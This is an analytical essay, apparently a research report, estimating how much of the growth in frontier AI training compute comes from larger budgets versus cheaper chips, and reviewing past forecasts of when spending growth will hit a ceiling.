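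| Frontier models, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Frontier models, with those systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| Five largest language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4 to 6 |

A notable model is one that is widely cited or used, set a record on a recognised test, or has historical importance. The 4.7 figure comes from a regression on 428 such models, though Epoch AI gives 4.4 in the accompanying text.

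Growth in frontier training compute slowed around 2018 to about 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the chips already available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of them, but that training runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters.

That figure leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go programs. Most of their training compute went into simulating games, and they used so much for their time that including them flattens the later trend. Epoch AI excludes them as untypical of modern machine learning. This is reasonable, but it raises the estimate from 3.3 to 4.2, a difference as large as the gap between the frontier and language-model trends.

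Epoch AI also checked these growth rates against individual models. Starting from GPT-3, if compute grew four times a year, the largest model in March 2023 would have used 1×10²⁵ FLOP, and if it grew five times a year, 3×10²⁵. GPT-4, released that month, used an estimated 2×10²⁵. For Gemini Ultra in December 2023, the predictions are 4×10²⁵ and 8×10²⁵, and the estimate is 5×10²⁵. Four to five times a year is therefore a fair summary of growth up to 2023.

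### A gap of about 1.27 a year

Cottier and colleagues estimate that training budgets have grown 2.4 times a year. Multiplied by price-performance growth of 1.38 times a year, that gives compute growth of 3.3 times a year, but frontier training compute has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. The gap is a factor of about 1.27 a year, which would compound to more than threefold over five years. If the 4.2 and 2.4 figures are both right, the number of operations a dollar buys in a training run has grown 1.75 times a year, much faster than the 1.38 trend for 32-bit chips.

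Shorter number formats are the obvious candidate to explain the gap. Cottier and colleagues note that their rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year is for 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out one-time gains from shorter formats. Epoch AI estimates that gain at 8 times over ten years, or 1.23 times a year, which would close most of the gap.

The prices of Nvidia's main data-centre chips suggest a smaller effect. The first four rows below use the speeds and prices that Cottier and colleagues collected. The H100's speed is from the 2023 hardware study, and its price is the $30,000 that Epoch AI uses for 2023.

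| Chip | On sale | Speed (trillion operations per second) | Price | Speed per dollar (K80 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | November 2014 | 8 (32-bit) | $5,000 | 1.0 |
| P100 | June 2016 | 19 (16-bit) | $5,699 | 2.1 |
| V100 | March 2018 | 125 (16-bit) | $11,458 | 6.8 |
| A100 | May 2020 | 312 (16-bit) | $15,000 | 13.0 |
| H100 | September 2022 | 990 (16-bit) | $30,000 | 20.6 |

From the K80 to the H100, speed per dollar rose about 21-fold in just under eight years, including the move to 16 bits. That is 1.47 times a year, only 1.07 times the 32-bit rate, which closes about a quarter of the gap on a log scale. These prices are not adjusted for inflation, so they slightly understate the gain. Nvidia raised its prices sixfold over the period, which offset much of the benefit of tensor cores. The largest gain came with the V100, which offered 3.3 times as much 16-bit speed per dollar as the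 P100, released less than two years earlier. The H100 came more than two years after the A100 and offered only 1.6 times as much.

Developers may also keep their chips busier. In Epoch AI's estimates for 22 frontier models, utilisation rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2). Epoch AI left this out of its own analysis because the sample was small and the trend slight. Multiplied by the 1.07 from the flagship chips, the rise in utilisation explains a factor of about 1.18 and leaves 1.08 unexplained.

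Differences in sample and period could easily account for the remaining gap. The cost series covers models from late 2015 to 2023, the 4.2 figure covers frontier models from 2018 to May 2024, and the 1.38 figure covers chips from 2010 to 2023. Adding the AlphaGo systems back lowers compute growth to 3.3, which matches the product of the two factors.

The gap may not exist. If the errors in the three rates are independent, their 90% intervals combine to a gap between 0.96 and 1.67, where 1 means no gap. The true interval is probably narrower, because Cottier and colleagues calculated some chip-hours from training compute, so the errors are partly shared. I would not rely on any single explanation for a difference this uncertain.

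### What share of the growth spending explains

The budget's share of the growth in compute, measured in logarithms, depends on what explains the 1.27-fold gap. If the whole gap reflects cheaper computation, from shorter number formats and higher chip utilization, the share is 61% (log 2.4 / log 4.2). If the gap is noise and is left out of the calculation, the share is 73%. If the whole gap is spending growth that the cost estimates missed, the share is 78%.

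Epoch AI puts growth in AI budgets at two to three times a year. If price-performance grows by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 a year, spending explains between about two thirds and four fifths of the growth in compute.

| Budget growth per year | Price-performance growth per year | Product | Budget's log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0× | 1.4× | 2.8× | 67% |
| 2.0× | 1.3× | 2.6× | 73% |
| 2.4× | 1.38× | 3.3× | 73% |
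| 3.0× | 1.4× | 4.2× | 77% |
| 3.0× | 1.3× | 3.9× | 81% |
| 3.5× | 1.49× | 5.2× | 76% |

Measured training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year. Multiplying budget growth by the improvement in computation per dollar gives a figure near that only if budgets have grown by a factor of about three or more a year. This favours the upper part of the range of estimates for budget growth, unless computation per dollar has improved much faster than chip prices suggest.

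The last row uses the figures Epoch AI listed in November 2026. Their product, 5.2, is close to Epoch's figure of 5 for growth in training compute, but the agreement is weak evidence because the 3.5 may itself have been derived from compute growth. The periods also differ, since the 1.49 is for chips sold since 2023 and the 5 is for language models trained since 2020.

The 1.49 figure comes from chip sales and prices, so it is independent of the compute estimates. Dividing compute growth by it is therefore a legitimate way to estimate budget growth, but this leaves no separate figure to check the result against. An independent test would need developers' own records of what they paid for particular runs.

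Spending's share of compute growth can be calculated from cost estimates for individual training runs, without relying on a price-performance trend. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute rose 68-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while its cost estimates rose 20-fold, so spending's share was 71%. The share was 77% from Google's PaLM to Gemini Ultra and 80% from GPT-4 to Grok 4. However, the result can depend heavily on the starting model. OpenAI Five cost more than GPT-3 but used less than a quarter of the compute. From OpenAI Five to Grok 4, compute rose about 7,500-fold and cost rose 125-fold, so spending's share was 54%.

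### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI also divides the growth in frontier training compute since 2018 among three hardware trends. On a logarithmic scale, about 40% of the growth came from more chips (1.69x a year), a third from longer training runs (1.53x a year) and just over a quarter from faster chips (1.41x a year).

Many models lack data on at least one factor, but for those with data on all three, Epoch AI found that the product of the factors grew 4.27 times a year, against 4.17 for training compute measured directly. The split between the factors is fairly stable. Using the five largest models at any time instead of the ten largest raises the share of growth from chip numbers to 48%. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in speed per chip to 1.6 times a year, possibly because the earlier start includes more of the shift to tensor cores.

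Developers pay for more chips and for longer training runs, which together account for 73% of the growth in compute.

Some of the gain from faster chips also comes from spending, because faster chips cost more. If the rise in chip prices, about 4% a year, is counted as spending, the budget's share of compute growth is 77%. Prices of Nvidia's best chips have risen faster. Between the K80 and the H100, price grew about 26% a year and speed about 85%, so on a log scale, higher prices account for more than a third of the speed gain. If higher prices also accounted for a third of the speed gain in frontier runs, the budget's share would be 82%.

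Growth in the number of chips and growth in their speed multiply to 2.4 times a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports the same growth in the computing power used for frontier runs. Cottier and colleagues also find that budgets grow 2.4 times a year, but this match is a coincidence. Computing power is measured in operations per second rather than dollars, and budgets also grow with the length of runs.

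### What would overturn the finding

Spending would account for less than half of the growth if computation per dollar had grown faster than budgets. With compute growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, budgets would have to grow by less than 2.05 a year, the square root of 4.2, and computation per dollar by more. The lower end of Cottier and colleagues' interval for budget growth, 2.0, is just below that threshold. But no estimate of growth in chip price-performance over several years comes near 2.05, and even the upper end of the interval for purchases since 2023 is 1.66. Improvements in number formats and utilisation would have to make up the difference every year.

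An error in the cost estimates that changed over time could also make spending wrongly appear to explain most of the growth in compute, but it would have to be large. Spending would explain only half if budgets had grown by a factor of 2.05 per year instead of 2.4. For the estimates to be off by that much over eight years, the costs of the latest models would have to be about 3.5 times too high relative to those of the earliest. If the error were in chip-hours, it would usually inflate the estimates of training compute as well, and correcting both by the same factor would still leave spending explaining 56% of the growth.

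The error would have to be in the price of a chip-hour, for example if large buyers now get discounts that outsiders don't see. Cottier and colleagues consider their GPU prices accurate to within a factor of two, so a drift by a factor of 3.5 would be surprising. Their TPU prices are less certain, to within a factor of four, but budget growth is higher, at 3.0, when models trained on TPUs are excluded.

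Over shorter periods, cheaper computation could contribute nearly as much as spending. Chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, while the highest estimated cost of any run grew by a factor of about 2.0 a year between GPT-4 and mid-2026. If both rates applied to the same runs, spending would account for 52% of the growth in compute. That could happen as Blackwell clusters take over frontier training. Spending's share would rise again once the new chips were standard, as long as budgets kept growing.

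Changing the cost measure shifts the share of compute growth explained by spending more than most of the errors do. If spending means the price of the cluster, the 33% that comes from longer runs no longer counts, because that price does not depend on run length. The physical split then leaves about 44% for more chips and more expensive ones. Cottier and colleagues directly estimated that cluster prices grew 2.5 times a year, which would be 64% of compute growth of 4.2 times a year. The two results disagree and come from different sets of models, so the share is much less certain for acquisition cost than for amortised cost.

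Better algorithms do not affect any of these shares, because they reduce the number of operations a model needs to reach a given level of performance, while training compute is the number of operations the developer used.

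## The view that technology is what makes the spending happen

Larger budgets account for roughly two thirds to four fifths of the growth in training compute. Someone who believes that technology drives the spending can accept that split and still object to calling the growth financial rather than technological. On this view, developers bought more chips because engineers had learned to use them together and researchers had shown that larger runs gave better models. A laboratory with $500 million to spend in 2016 could not have trained anything like Grok 4. OpenAI's 2018 study of compute growth credited both the researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and the organisations willing to pay for them.

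### Training one model on thousands of chips

GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would fill more than four of them, and the intermediate results of training take up several times more space than the parameters. Engineers spread the work over many chips in three ways, which they usually combine.

In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The copies then average the changes they calculated, so they all make the same update. Adding copies makes the batch larger, but beyond a certain size a larger batch hardly improves the update, so extra copies do little to shorten the run.

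Tensor parallelism splits the large matrix multiplications inside each layer of the model across chips. Each chip multiplies one block, and the chips must combine their partial results several times per layer before the next layer can start, so the links between them must be very fast. An H100 can send about 450 gigabytes a second to the other chips in its server but typically only about 50 to chips in other servers. Engineers therefore tend to keep tensor parallelism within one server.

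Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. Each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next group. This needs much less communication, but later groups wait at the start of each batch and earlier ones at the end. Developers reduce the waiting by cutting the batch into pieces and sending them through one after another. With *p* groups and *m* pieces, the chips are busy for a fraction *m* / (*m* + *p* − 1) of the time. Eight groups are busy 53% of the time with eight pieces and 90% with 64.

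The three methods can be combined, which multiplies the number of chips a run can use. Splitting each layer over 8 chips and the model into 16 pipeline stages takes 128 chips per copy of the model. Training 192 copies then takes 24,576 chips. Google published a pipeline method called GPipe in 2018, and Nvidia published a tensor method called Megatron-LM in 2019, shortly before the first runs that needed them.

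The number of chips in a frontier run has grown by a factor of 1.69 a year since 2018, and the accounting counts all of those chips as spending. Without parallel training methods, developers could not have put most of that money to use. But the methods only set an upper limit on useful spending. They don't explain why developers moved toward that limit so quickly, and Google and Nvidia developed the methods partly because they already wanted larger models.

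### Algorithms that get more from each operation

According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, better algorithms cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year, and this probably leads developers to spend more on compute. Many commentators predicted that spending would fall in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek matched Meta's Llama 3.1-405B with a model trained on about a tenth of the compute.

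Epoch AI argues the opposite and distinguishes two effects of an algorithmic improvement. The access effect lets more developers reach an existing level of performance. The performance effect raises the level that the largest runs can reach, which makes those runs more attractive. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, mostly has an access effect. DeepSeek's main innovations should also work at larger scales than anyone has tried, so they give developers a reason to scale up further.

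As evidence, Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. This rules out the claim that better algorithms always reduce spending, but it doesn't show that they caused the increase, since many other things changed over the same years.

The pace of algorithmic progress is also in dispute. The threefold estimate covers 2012 to 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at 2023 to 2025 and fits a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. It finds a 16- to 60-fold saving in compute per year, including post-training. Matching an existing capability is easier than reaching it first, partly because of distillation, so this rate is a poor guide to what a developer gains on its largest run.

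*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects the usual exponential estimates of algorithmic progress as too high. As a check, it uses nanochat, a small training package from 2025 that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 at one six-hundredth of the cost. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 2.6 a year. Cheaper chips account for a factor of 1.38 a year, which leaves a factor of about 1.9 for algorithms, data and everything else.

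Some of this progress results from larger budgets. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested individual innovations and found that most gave small gains that were the same at any scale and together came to less than tenfold. Most of the past decade's gain in pre-training efficiency came from innovations that save more compute as runs get larger. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by University of Chicago researchers, reviewed the literature and found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. An innovation that helps only at scale is a good reason to scale up, but developers could not have found it or benefited from it without already having scaled up.

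### Chip makers' profits count as spending

Price-performance is calculated from what buyers pay. If Nvidia doubles a chip's performance at the same production cost and also doubles its price, measured price-performance does not change, and the whole improvement is counted as a larger budget.

Nvidia's margins are large enough for this to matter. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, $107.6 billion of it from data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts the gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, at 74.8%, so buyers paid about four times what the products cost to make.

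Companies that design their own chips avoid much of this markup, which explains much of their chips' advantage in performance per dollar. By Epoch AI's estimates, a dollar that Google spent on its TPU v6e in late 2025 bought 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300, and a dollar that Amazon spent on its Trainium2 bought 1.9 times as much. Of the three prices, only the GB300's includes the chip designer's profit. If Nvidia sold the GB300 at production cost, it would offer about 1.6 times the TPU's performance per dollar, assuming Nvidia's company-wide margin applies to that chip.

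A high margin makes budgets larger, but they grow faster only if the margin rises. Nvidia's gross margin was about 56% in the fiscal year to January 2016, when buyers paid 2.3 times the production cost. The increase since then has added about 5% a year to prices. Counting that 5% as technical progress lowers the budget's share of compute growth from 76% to 73%, using Epoch AI's latest growth rates. The margin was still only about 57% in the year to January 2023. Measured from then, the markup has grown by 15% a year, and the same adjustment lowers the budget's share to 67%. Both calculations probably overstate the correction because they apply Nvidia's markup to the whole budget, although Google doesn't pay it for its runs and it doesn't apply to energy.

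The argument from margins supports the technological reading of the accounts but weakens the claim that cheaper chips cause the spending. When Nvidia keeps the gain as profit, buyers don't see a lower price that would lead them to purchase more. Competition among eager buyers for scarce chips would also raise margins. Custom chips may reverse some of the effect. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026).

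### The elasticity test

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to price. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity sold by about 2%. (Economists write it with a minus sign, omitted here.) When the price falls, total spending rises only if the elasticity is above 1. At an elasticity of 1, buyers purchase more but spend the same total. If the price of computation falls by a factor of *g* each year and the elasticity *ε* is constant, the quantity bought grows by a factor of *g*^*ε* a year and spending by a factor of *g*^(*ε* − 1).

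Suppose that falling prices alone caused training compute to grow fivefold a year while a dollar bought 1.49 times as much. The elasticity would have to be:

ε = ln 5 / ln 1.49 = 1.61 / 0.40 ≈ 4.0

This elasticity is also 1 divided by the share of growth that comes from cheaper computation. If budgets account for two thirds to four fifths of the growth, it would have to be between 3 and 5.

Measured elasticities are much lower. Economists estimated an elasticity of about 1.3 for computer hardware across 41 countries in the 1990s, within a range of 1.1 to 1.8. The highest values come from data on only the United States and France, in regressions that did not separate the effect of price from other causes of growing demand.

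Spending on computing can also become less responsive to falling prices. The inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Epoch AI notes that spending on computers rose from a negligible share of US output in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, so demand was elastic. It also notes that the share has since fallen to about 0.6%, even as prices kept falling.

For language models, the best evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared providers that sell the same open-source model at different prices, which holds quality constant. They estimated price elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11. These are probably too high for the market as a whole, because a customer who moves to a cheaper seller of the same model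 adds nothing to total demand, and OpenRouter automatically sends some requests to cheaper sellers. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) repeated the analysis on more detailed data, with controls for each model on each date and for each provider, and found small, statistically insignificant elasticities.

Lisk (2026) estimated the price elasticity of demand at 0.78, or 1.10 with a different assumption about the size of the potential market. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes demand as inelastic overall. Cheap models attract hobbyists and automated pipelines, while businesses with critical tasks pay high prices for better ones.

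The table applies these elasticities first to chip prices alone, then to chip prices combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. The second case is the strongest form of the technological view, because it treats developers as buying effective compute, which is operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Each year, effective compute has grown 15-fold and its price has fallen by a factor of about 4.5, so the required elasticity drops from 4.0 to 1.8. In both cases, actual budgets would have to grow 3.4-fold a year.

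| Elasticity | Basis | Yearly budget growth from cheaper chips | Yearly budget growth from cheaper chips and better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | Lisk, language models | 0.92× | 0.72× |
| 1.11 | Demirer and colleagues, language models | 1.04× | 1.18× |
| 1.3 | Computer hardware, 41 countries | 1.13× | 1.57× |
| 1.8 | Computer hardware, top of the range | 1.38× | 3.3× |

At elasticities of 1.1 to 1.3, cheaper chips explain between 4% and 10% of the growth in budgets on a logarithmic scale. Adding better algorithms raises this to between 14% and 37%. An elasticity of 1.8 explains nearly all of it, but only with the highest hardware estimate and the full threefold gain from algorithms. If algorithms improve by only 1.9 times a year, as the nanochat comparison suggests, the required elasticity is about 2.2, above every measured value.

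These estimates measure demand for computers or for the use of finished models, not for training runs, and mostly over short periods. Demirer and colleagues read their results as evidence against large rebound effects in the short run, but they note that firms take time to adopt a new technology and that demand could respond much more strongly over several years. So the test cannot exclude a long-run elasticity of 2, though one of 4 would be far above any economists have measured in these markets.

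The timing of chip purchases is also a problem for the price explanation, because spending grew fastest when prices were hardly falling. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose sevenfold between the start of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, while performance per dollar rose only about 6%. If price had caused that increase, the elasticity of spending with respect to performance per dollar would have been over 30. From then to the end of 2025, performance per dollar more than doubled, but spending grew only 2.2-fold. The data include chips for serving users as well as for training, but falling prices alone would not produce this pattern for either use.

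### What buyers expect from a larger run

Economists distinguish a movement along a demand curve, when buyers respond to a lower price, from a shift of the curve, when they want more at every price. The purchases of 2023 and early 2024 look like a shift, which means buyers had come to expect more from the same amount of computation.

A simple model shows what those expectations would have to be. Suppose a developer expects a model trained with *C* operations to be worth *v* × *C*^*s*, where *s* lies between 0 and 1, and pays a price *p* per operation. Profit is highest where the last operation earns exactly what it costs:

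s × v × C^(s − 1) = p

Solving for *C* gives an elasticity of 1 / (1 − *s*). An elasticity of 4 requires an *s* of 0.75, which means a run with ten times the compute would have to produce a model worth 5.6 times as much. At an elasticity of 1.3, the model would be worth only 1.7 times as much. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law predicts how far the loss will fall, but not what customers will pay for the improvement. A rise in *v*, the expected value of a model of any given size, increases the budget even if chip prices and *s* stay the same.

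*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) offers one account of how model quality becomes revenue. Each potential customer has a minimum quality below which they will not pay, and the price a developer can charge rises with the number of customers whose minimum the model meets. A better model is worth much more if many customers' minimums are just above the current quality, and little more if the current model already meets most of them.

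Usage data give some support to both possibilities. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell a thousandfold in two years, yet the average list price of the input tokens customers bought stayed near $1 per million through 2025 because many customers moved to better models. But only a small fraction of the tokens came from models at the frontier, so the value of the largest runs depends heavily on what developers think customers will want later.

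Technical results probably changed those expectations too. Epoch AI estimates that larger scale produced about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the past decade, so developers had good reason to see more compute as the surest way to a better model. In that sense technology did cause much of the spending, more through evidence of what large runs can do than through cheaper computation.

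This makes it easier to separate the components of the growth from its causes. If chips had stopped improving while algorithms and expectations developed as they did, then at an elasticity of 1.3, budgets would still have grown by a factor of about 3.0 a year instead of 3.4, and training compute by a factor of 3.0 instead of 5. If budgets had been frozen while chips kept improving, compute would have grown by a factor of only 1.49 a year. Parallel training can't be compared in this way, because neither money nor better chips could have produced runs of this size without it.

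## The view that compute growth will slow when budgets stop growing

Some forecasters think that budgets for training runs will soon stop growing, or nearly stop. A run budget that more than doubles every year soon overtakes anything that grows more slowly, and the US economy grows by perhaps 3% a year. Growth in compute that comes mostly from rising budgets therefore can't continue indefinitely. Forecasters have been trying to calculate when it will end since 2018, and some of the years they named have already passed.

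The calculation needs three numbers:

years left = log(ceiling ÷ current budget) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of the budget)

The ceiling is the most that anyone would spend on one run. When budgets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, a ceiling ten times higher postpones the end of that growth by only 2.6 years, because the formula takes the ceiling's logarithm. The growth factor matters far more, and the early forecasts' estimates of it were badly wrong.

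### Compute growth on a flat budget

The table shows how fast compute grows at different rates of budget growth if a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year.

| Budget growth per year | Compute growth per year | Compute after three years | Time to a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4× | 5.0× | 125× | 1.4 years |
| 2.0× | 3.0× | 26× | 2.1 years |
| 1.5× | 2.2× | 11× | 2.9 years |
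| none | 1.5× | 3.3× | 5.8 years |

At the older rate of price-performance improvement, a factor of 1.38 a year, compute on a flat budget grows only 2.6-fold in three years and takes about seven years to grow tenfold. If Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law still holds, three years of fivefold annual growth in compute lower a model's loss by about 21%, and three years on a flat budget lower it by about 6%.

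A developer whose total spending has stopped growing can still enlarge its final runs for a while by taking chips from experiments. Final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Raising that share to 30% would triple the run budget once, which is equal to about eight months of growth at the present pace. It would also leave researchers with fewer chips for finding better algorithms.

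### Forecasts based on the trend of 2012 to 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. OpenAI expected cost to eventually limit the number of chips and physics to limit the efficiency of each chip, but it thought the trend could last several more years. The largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years with existing hardware technology.

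Growth fell below the trend almost immediately. AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in OpenAI's data, took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is roughly 8.6×10¹⁹ operations). GPT-3, released two and a half years later, took 3,640. *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a post from around 2021, reported less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Five more years at the old pace would have multiplied compute by about 200,000, but GPT-4, released less than five years after Brockman's testimony, used only about 130 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

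Two months after OpenAI's study, Carey (2018) estimated when the trend would become unaffordable in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the forecasting project AI Impacts. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. Compute per dollar was improving tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so costs had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years to keep up the trend. Carey took 1% of US GDP, or $200 billion, as the most a government would spend on one experiment, and estimated that the trend would reach that sum in five to six years. For private companies he used $20 billion, about the yearly R&D budget of Amazon or Google at the time, and got 3.5 to 4.5 years. (His formula mistakenly treats the number of years per tenfold increase as a yearly rate. Correcting it brings the dates forward by three to six months.) Even a new type of hardware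 that made computation a thousand times cheaper would add only three to four years.

Carey presented these dates as upper bounds, and they held, since the trend ended within ten years. But the largest runs then cost a few million dollars, thousands of times less than his ceiling for private companies, so the ceiling cannot be the reason the trend ended. The timing better fits Epoch AI's explanation that runs had outgrown the chips laboratories already had and now needed large dedicated clusters.

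Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended the same 3.4-month doubling from a later date and priced the compute at Google's cloud rates, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. On that trend, the largest training run would cost $450 million by the end of 2021, $13.25 billion by May 2023 (as much as the search for the Higgs boson), and more than US GDP by June 2026. Falling compute prices would delay the last date only to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and had perhaps broken already.

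Lohn and Musser were right that the trend had broken. They noted that even the trillion-parameter model whose training Nvidia had outlined would have been a year behind the trend if it had come out in October 2021. As of July 2026, the most expensive training run with a public cost estimate was Grok 4, which cost roughly one sixty-thousandth of US GDP.

Lohn and Musser's starting point was wrong, and so was much of what they inferred from the break. Nobody spent $450 million on a run in 2021. Ben Cottier's estimates for the most expensive known system of that year, Megatron-Turing NLG, are $2 million and $3 million. With budgets that low, rapid growth could continue for years before cost stopped it. They expected the field to shift from larger runs to better algorithms and more specialised applications. They offered this as one explanation for why GPT-4 was taking so long, suggesting that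 OpenAI had moved on to adapting GPT-3 into products such as its programming tool Codex. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also described demand for the largest models as slowing. GPT-4 then appeared in March 2023 and cost 20 times as much as GPT-3.

### Forecasts that assumed slower spending

Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, built a model with a longer timeline in 2020 as part of a forecast of when transformative AI would become affordable. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it leveled off at 1% of the GDP of the richest country. At that pace, the cost would take about 16 years to reach $233 billion, which was 1% of US GDP in 2021. She based the two-year doubling on her estimates of what companies would spend on a whole AI project and the share that would go to the final run.

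In 2022 Cotra lowered her estimate of how likely a $1 billion run was by 2025. Grok 4's $490 million is about half her original figure, and she had expected the most expensive run to be one that its developer never released. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten review of her forecast, judges that she came close on companies' willingness to spend, which is fair for the level of spending in 2025. She expected growth of 1.4 times a year after 2025, well below any estimate of past growth, and there has been little time to test that rate.

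Forecasters with good track records did much worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which about 30 "superforecasters", people chosen for their accuracy in earlier contests, predicted the cost of the largest AI experiment. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives their median for the end of 2024 as $35 million, which GPT-4 passed less than five months after the tournament closed. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would double every 8.4 years and reach only about $300 million in 2050, a figure Grok 4 passed in 2025. Many of them had estimated current costs and applied a modest multiplier, in effect assuming that the rapid growth was already over.

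Cottier's 2023 study for Epoch AI gives several forecasts of when a training run would cost $233 billion, and the dates depend heavily on the assumed growth rate.

| Basis | Starting cost | Growth per year | Year reached | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend for all notable systems | $3.3 million in mid-2022 | 3.1× | 2032 | 2031 to 2036 |
| Trend for large-scale systems | $3.3 million in mid-2022 | 1.6× | 2047 | 2035 to 2071 |
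| Cottier's own judgement | $200 million in 2025 | 2.0× | 2036 | 2032 to 2065 |
| The same, giving weight to Cotra's view | $380 million in 2025 | 1.6× | 2040 | 2033 to 2062 |

Cottier preferred the last row. He began with a mixture of the two historical trends, growth of about 2.5 times a year, which would have reached the ceiling around 2035. He thought that date had more than a 10% chance of being right but less than a 50% chance, so he cut the growth rate by a quarter on a logarithmic scale. Then he cut the original rate by half, in deference to Cotra. He said he chose the size of both cuts by intuition.

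His preferred forecast has held up better than his fitted line for large-scale systems. It starts at $380 million at the beginning of 2025 and grows 1.6 times a year, which gives about $480 million in July 2025, when Grok 4 appeared. The match with Grok 4's cost supports his starting value, which he had raised far above his trend lines to allow for underestimated costs. It is weak evidence about growth after 2025. The lack of a new record in the year after Grok 4 fits his slower rate, but secrecy could also explain it.

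### Extrapolating budgets to 2030

Starting from a $40 million training run in March 2023, the cost of a run would reach about $15 billion by the start of 2030 if it grew 2.4 times a year, and about $200 billion if it grew 3.5 times a year. The two rates come from different samples, so these figures are not the ends of a confidence interval for a single trend.

*Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a rate in between, 2.8 times a year. Starting from Grok 4 instead of GPT-4 narrows the range because fewer years are left to extrapolate.

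| Growth per year | Cost at the start of 2030, from GPT-4 | Cost at the start of 2030, from Grok 4 | 1% of US GDP reached, from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4× | $15 billion | $25 billion | late 2032 |
| 2.8× | $47 billion | $52 billion | autumn 2031 |
| 3.5× | $200 billion | $134 billion | summer 2030 |

The last column uses $300 billion, about 1% of current US GDP, which is an arbitrary share. Carey justified it with the Manhattan Project, but the figure he cited was the project's whole three-year cost as a share of one year's GDP. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts the project's peak year at 0.4% of GDP, about $122 billion today, and NASA's peak during the Apollo programme at 0.8%, about $244 billion. Lohn and Musser put Apollo at 2.2%. The highest of these figures is 5.5 times the lowest, but using one instead of the other changes the date by only two years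 at growth of 2.4 times a year, or 1.4 years at 3.5 times.

All of these figures are amortised costs, and buying the cluster for a 90-day run on new hardware costs about 13 times as much. A $300 billion cluster would allow a run with an amortised cost of about $24 billion, which the trend from Grok 4 reaches between the summer of 2028 and the end of 2029. The ceiling is about two to three years closer when measured by the capital needed instead of amortised cost. This comparison is somewhat harsh, since the cluster would do other work for years and its whole price would not have to be recovered from one model.

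A ceiling set by GDP also assumes that AI won't change how fast the economy grows. Carey estimated that output would have to grow tenfold or more a year to sustain the 2018 trend for much longer than a decade, and he thought only extremely powerful AI could cause that. The slower trend since then would require less growth, but still far more than any economy has achieved. The more common reply is that companies don't need a fixed share of GDP as long as the revenue from each model pays for the next one. Limits on chips and power might slow compute growth in the largest runs before money does.

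### What slower compute growth would do to capabilities

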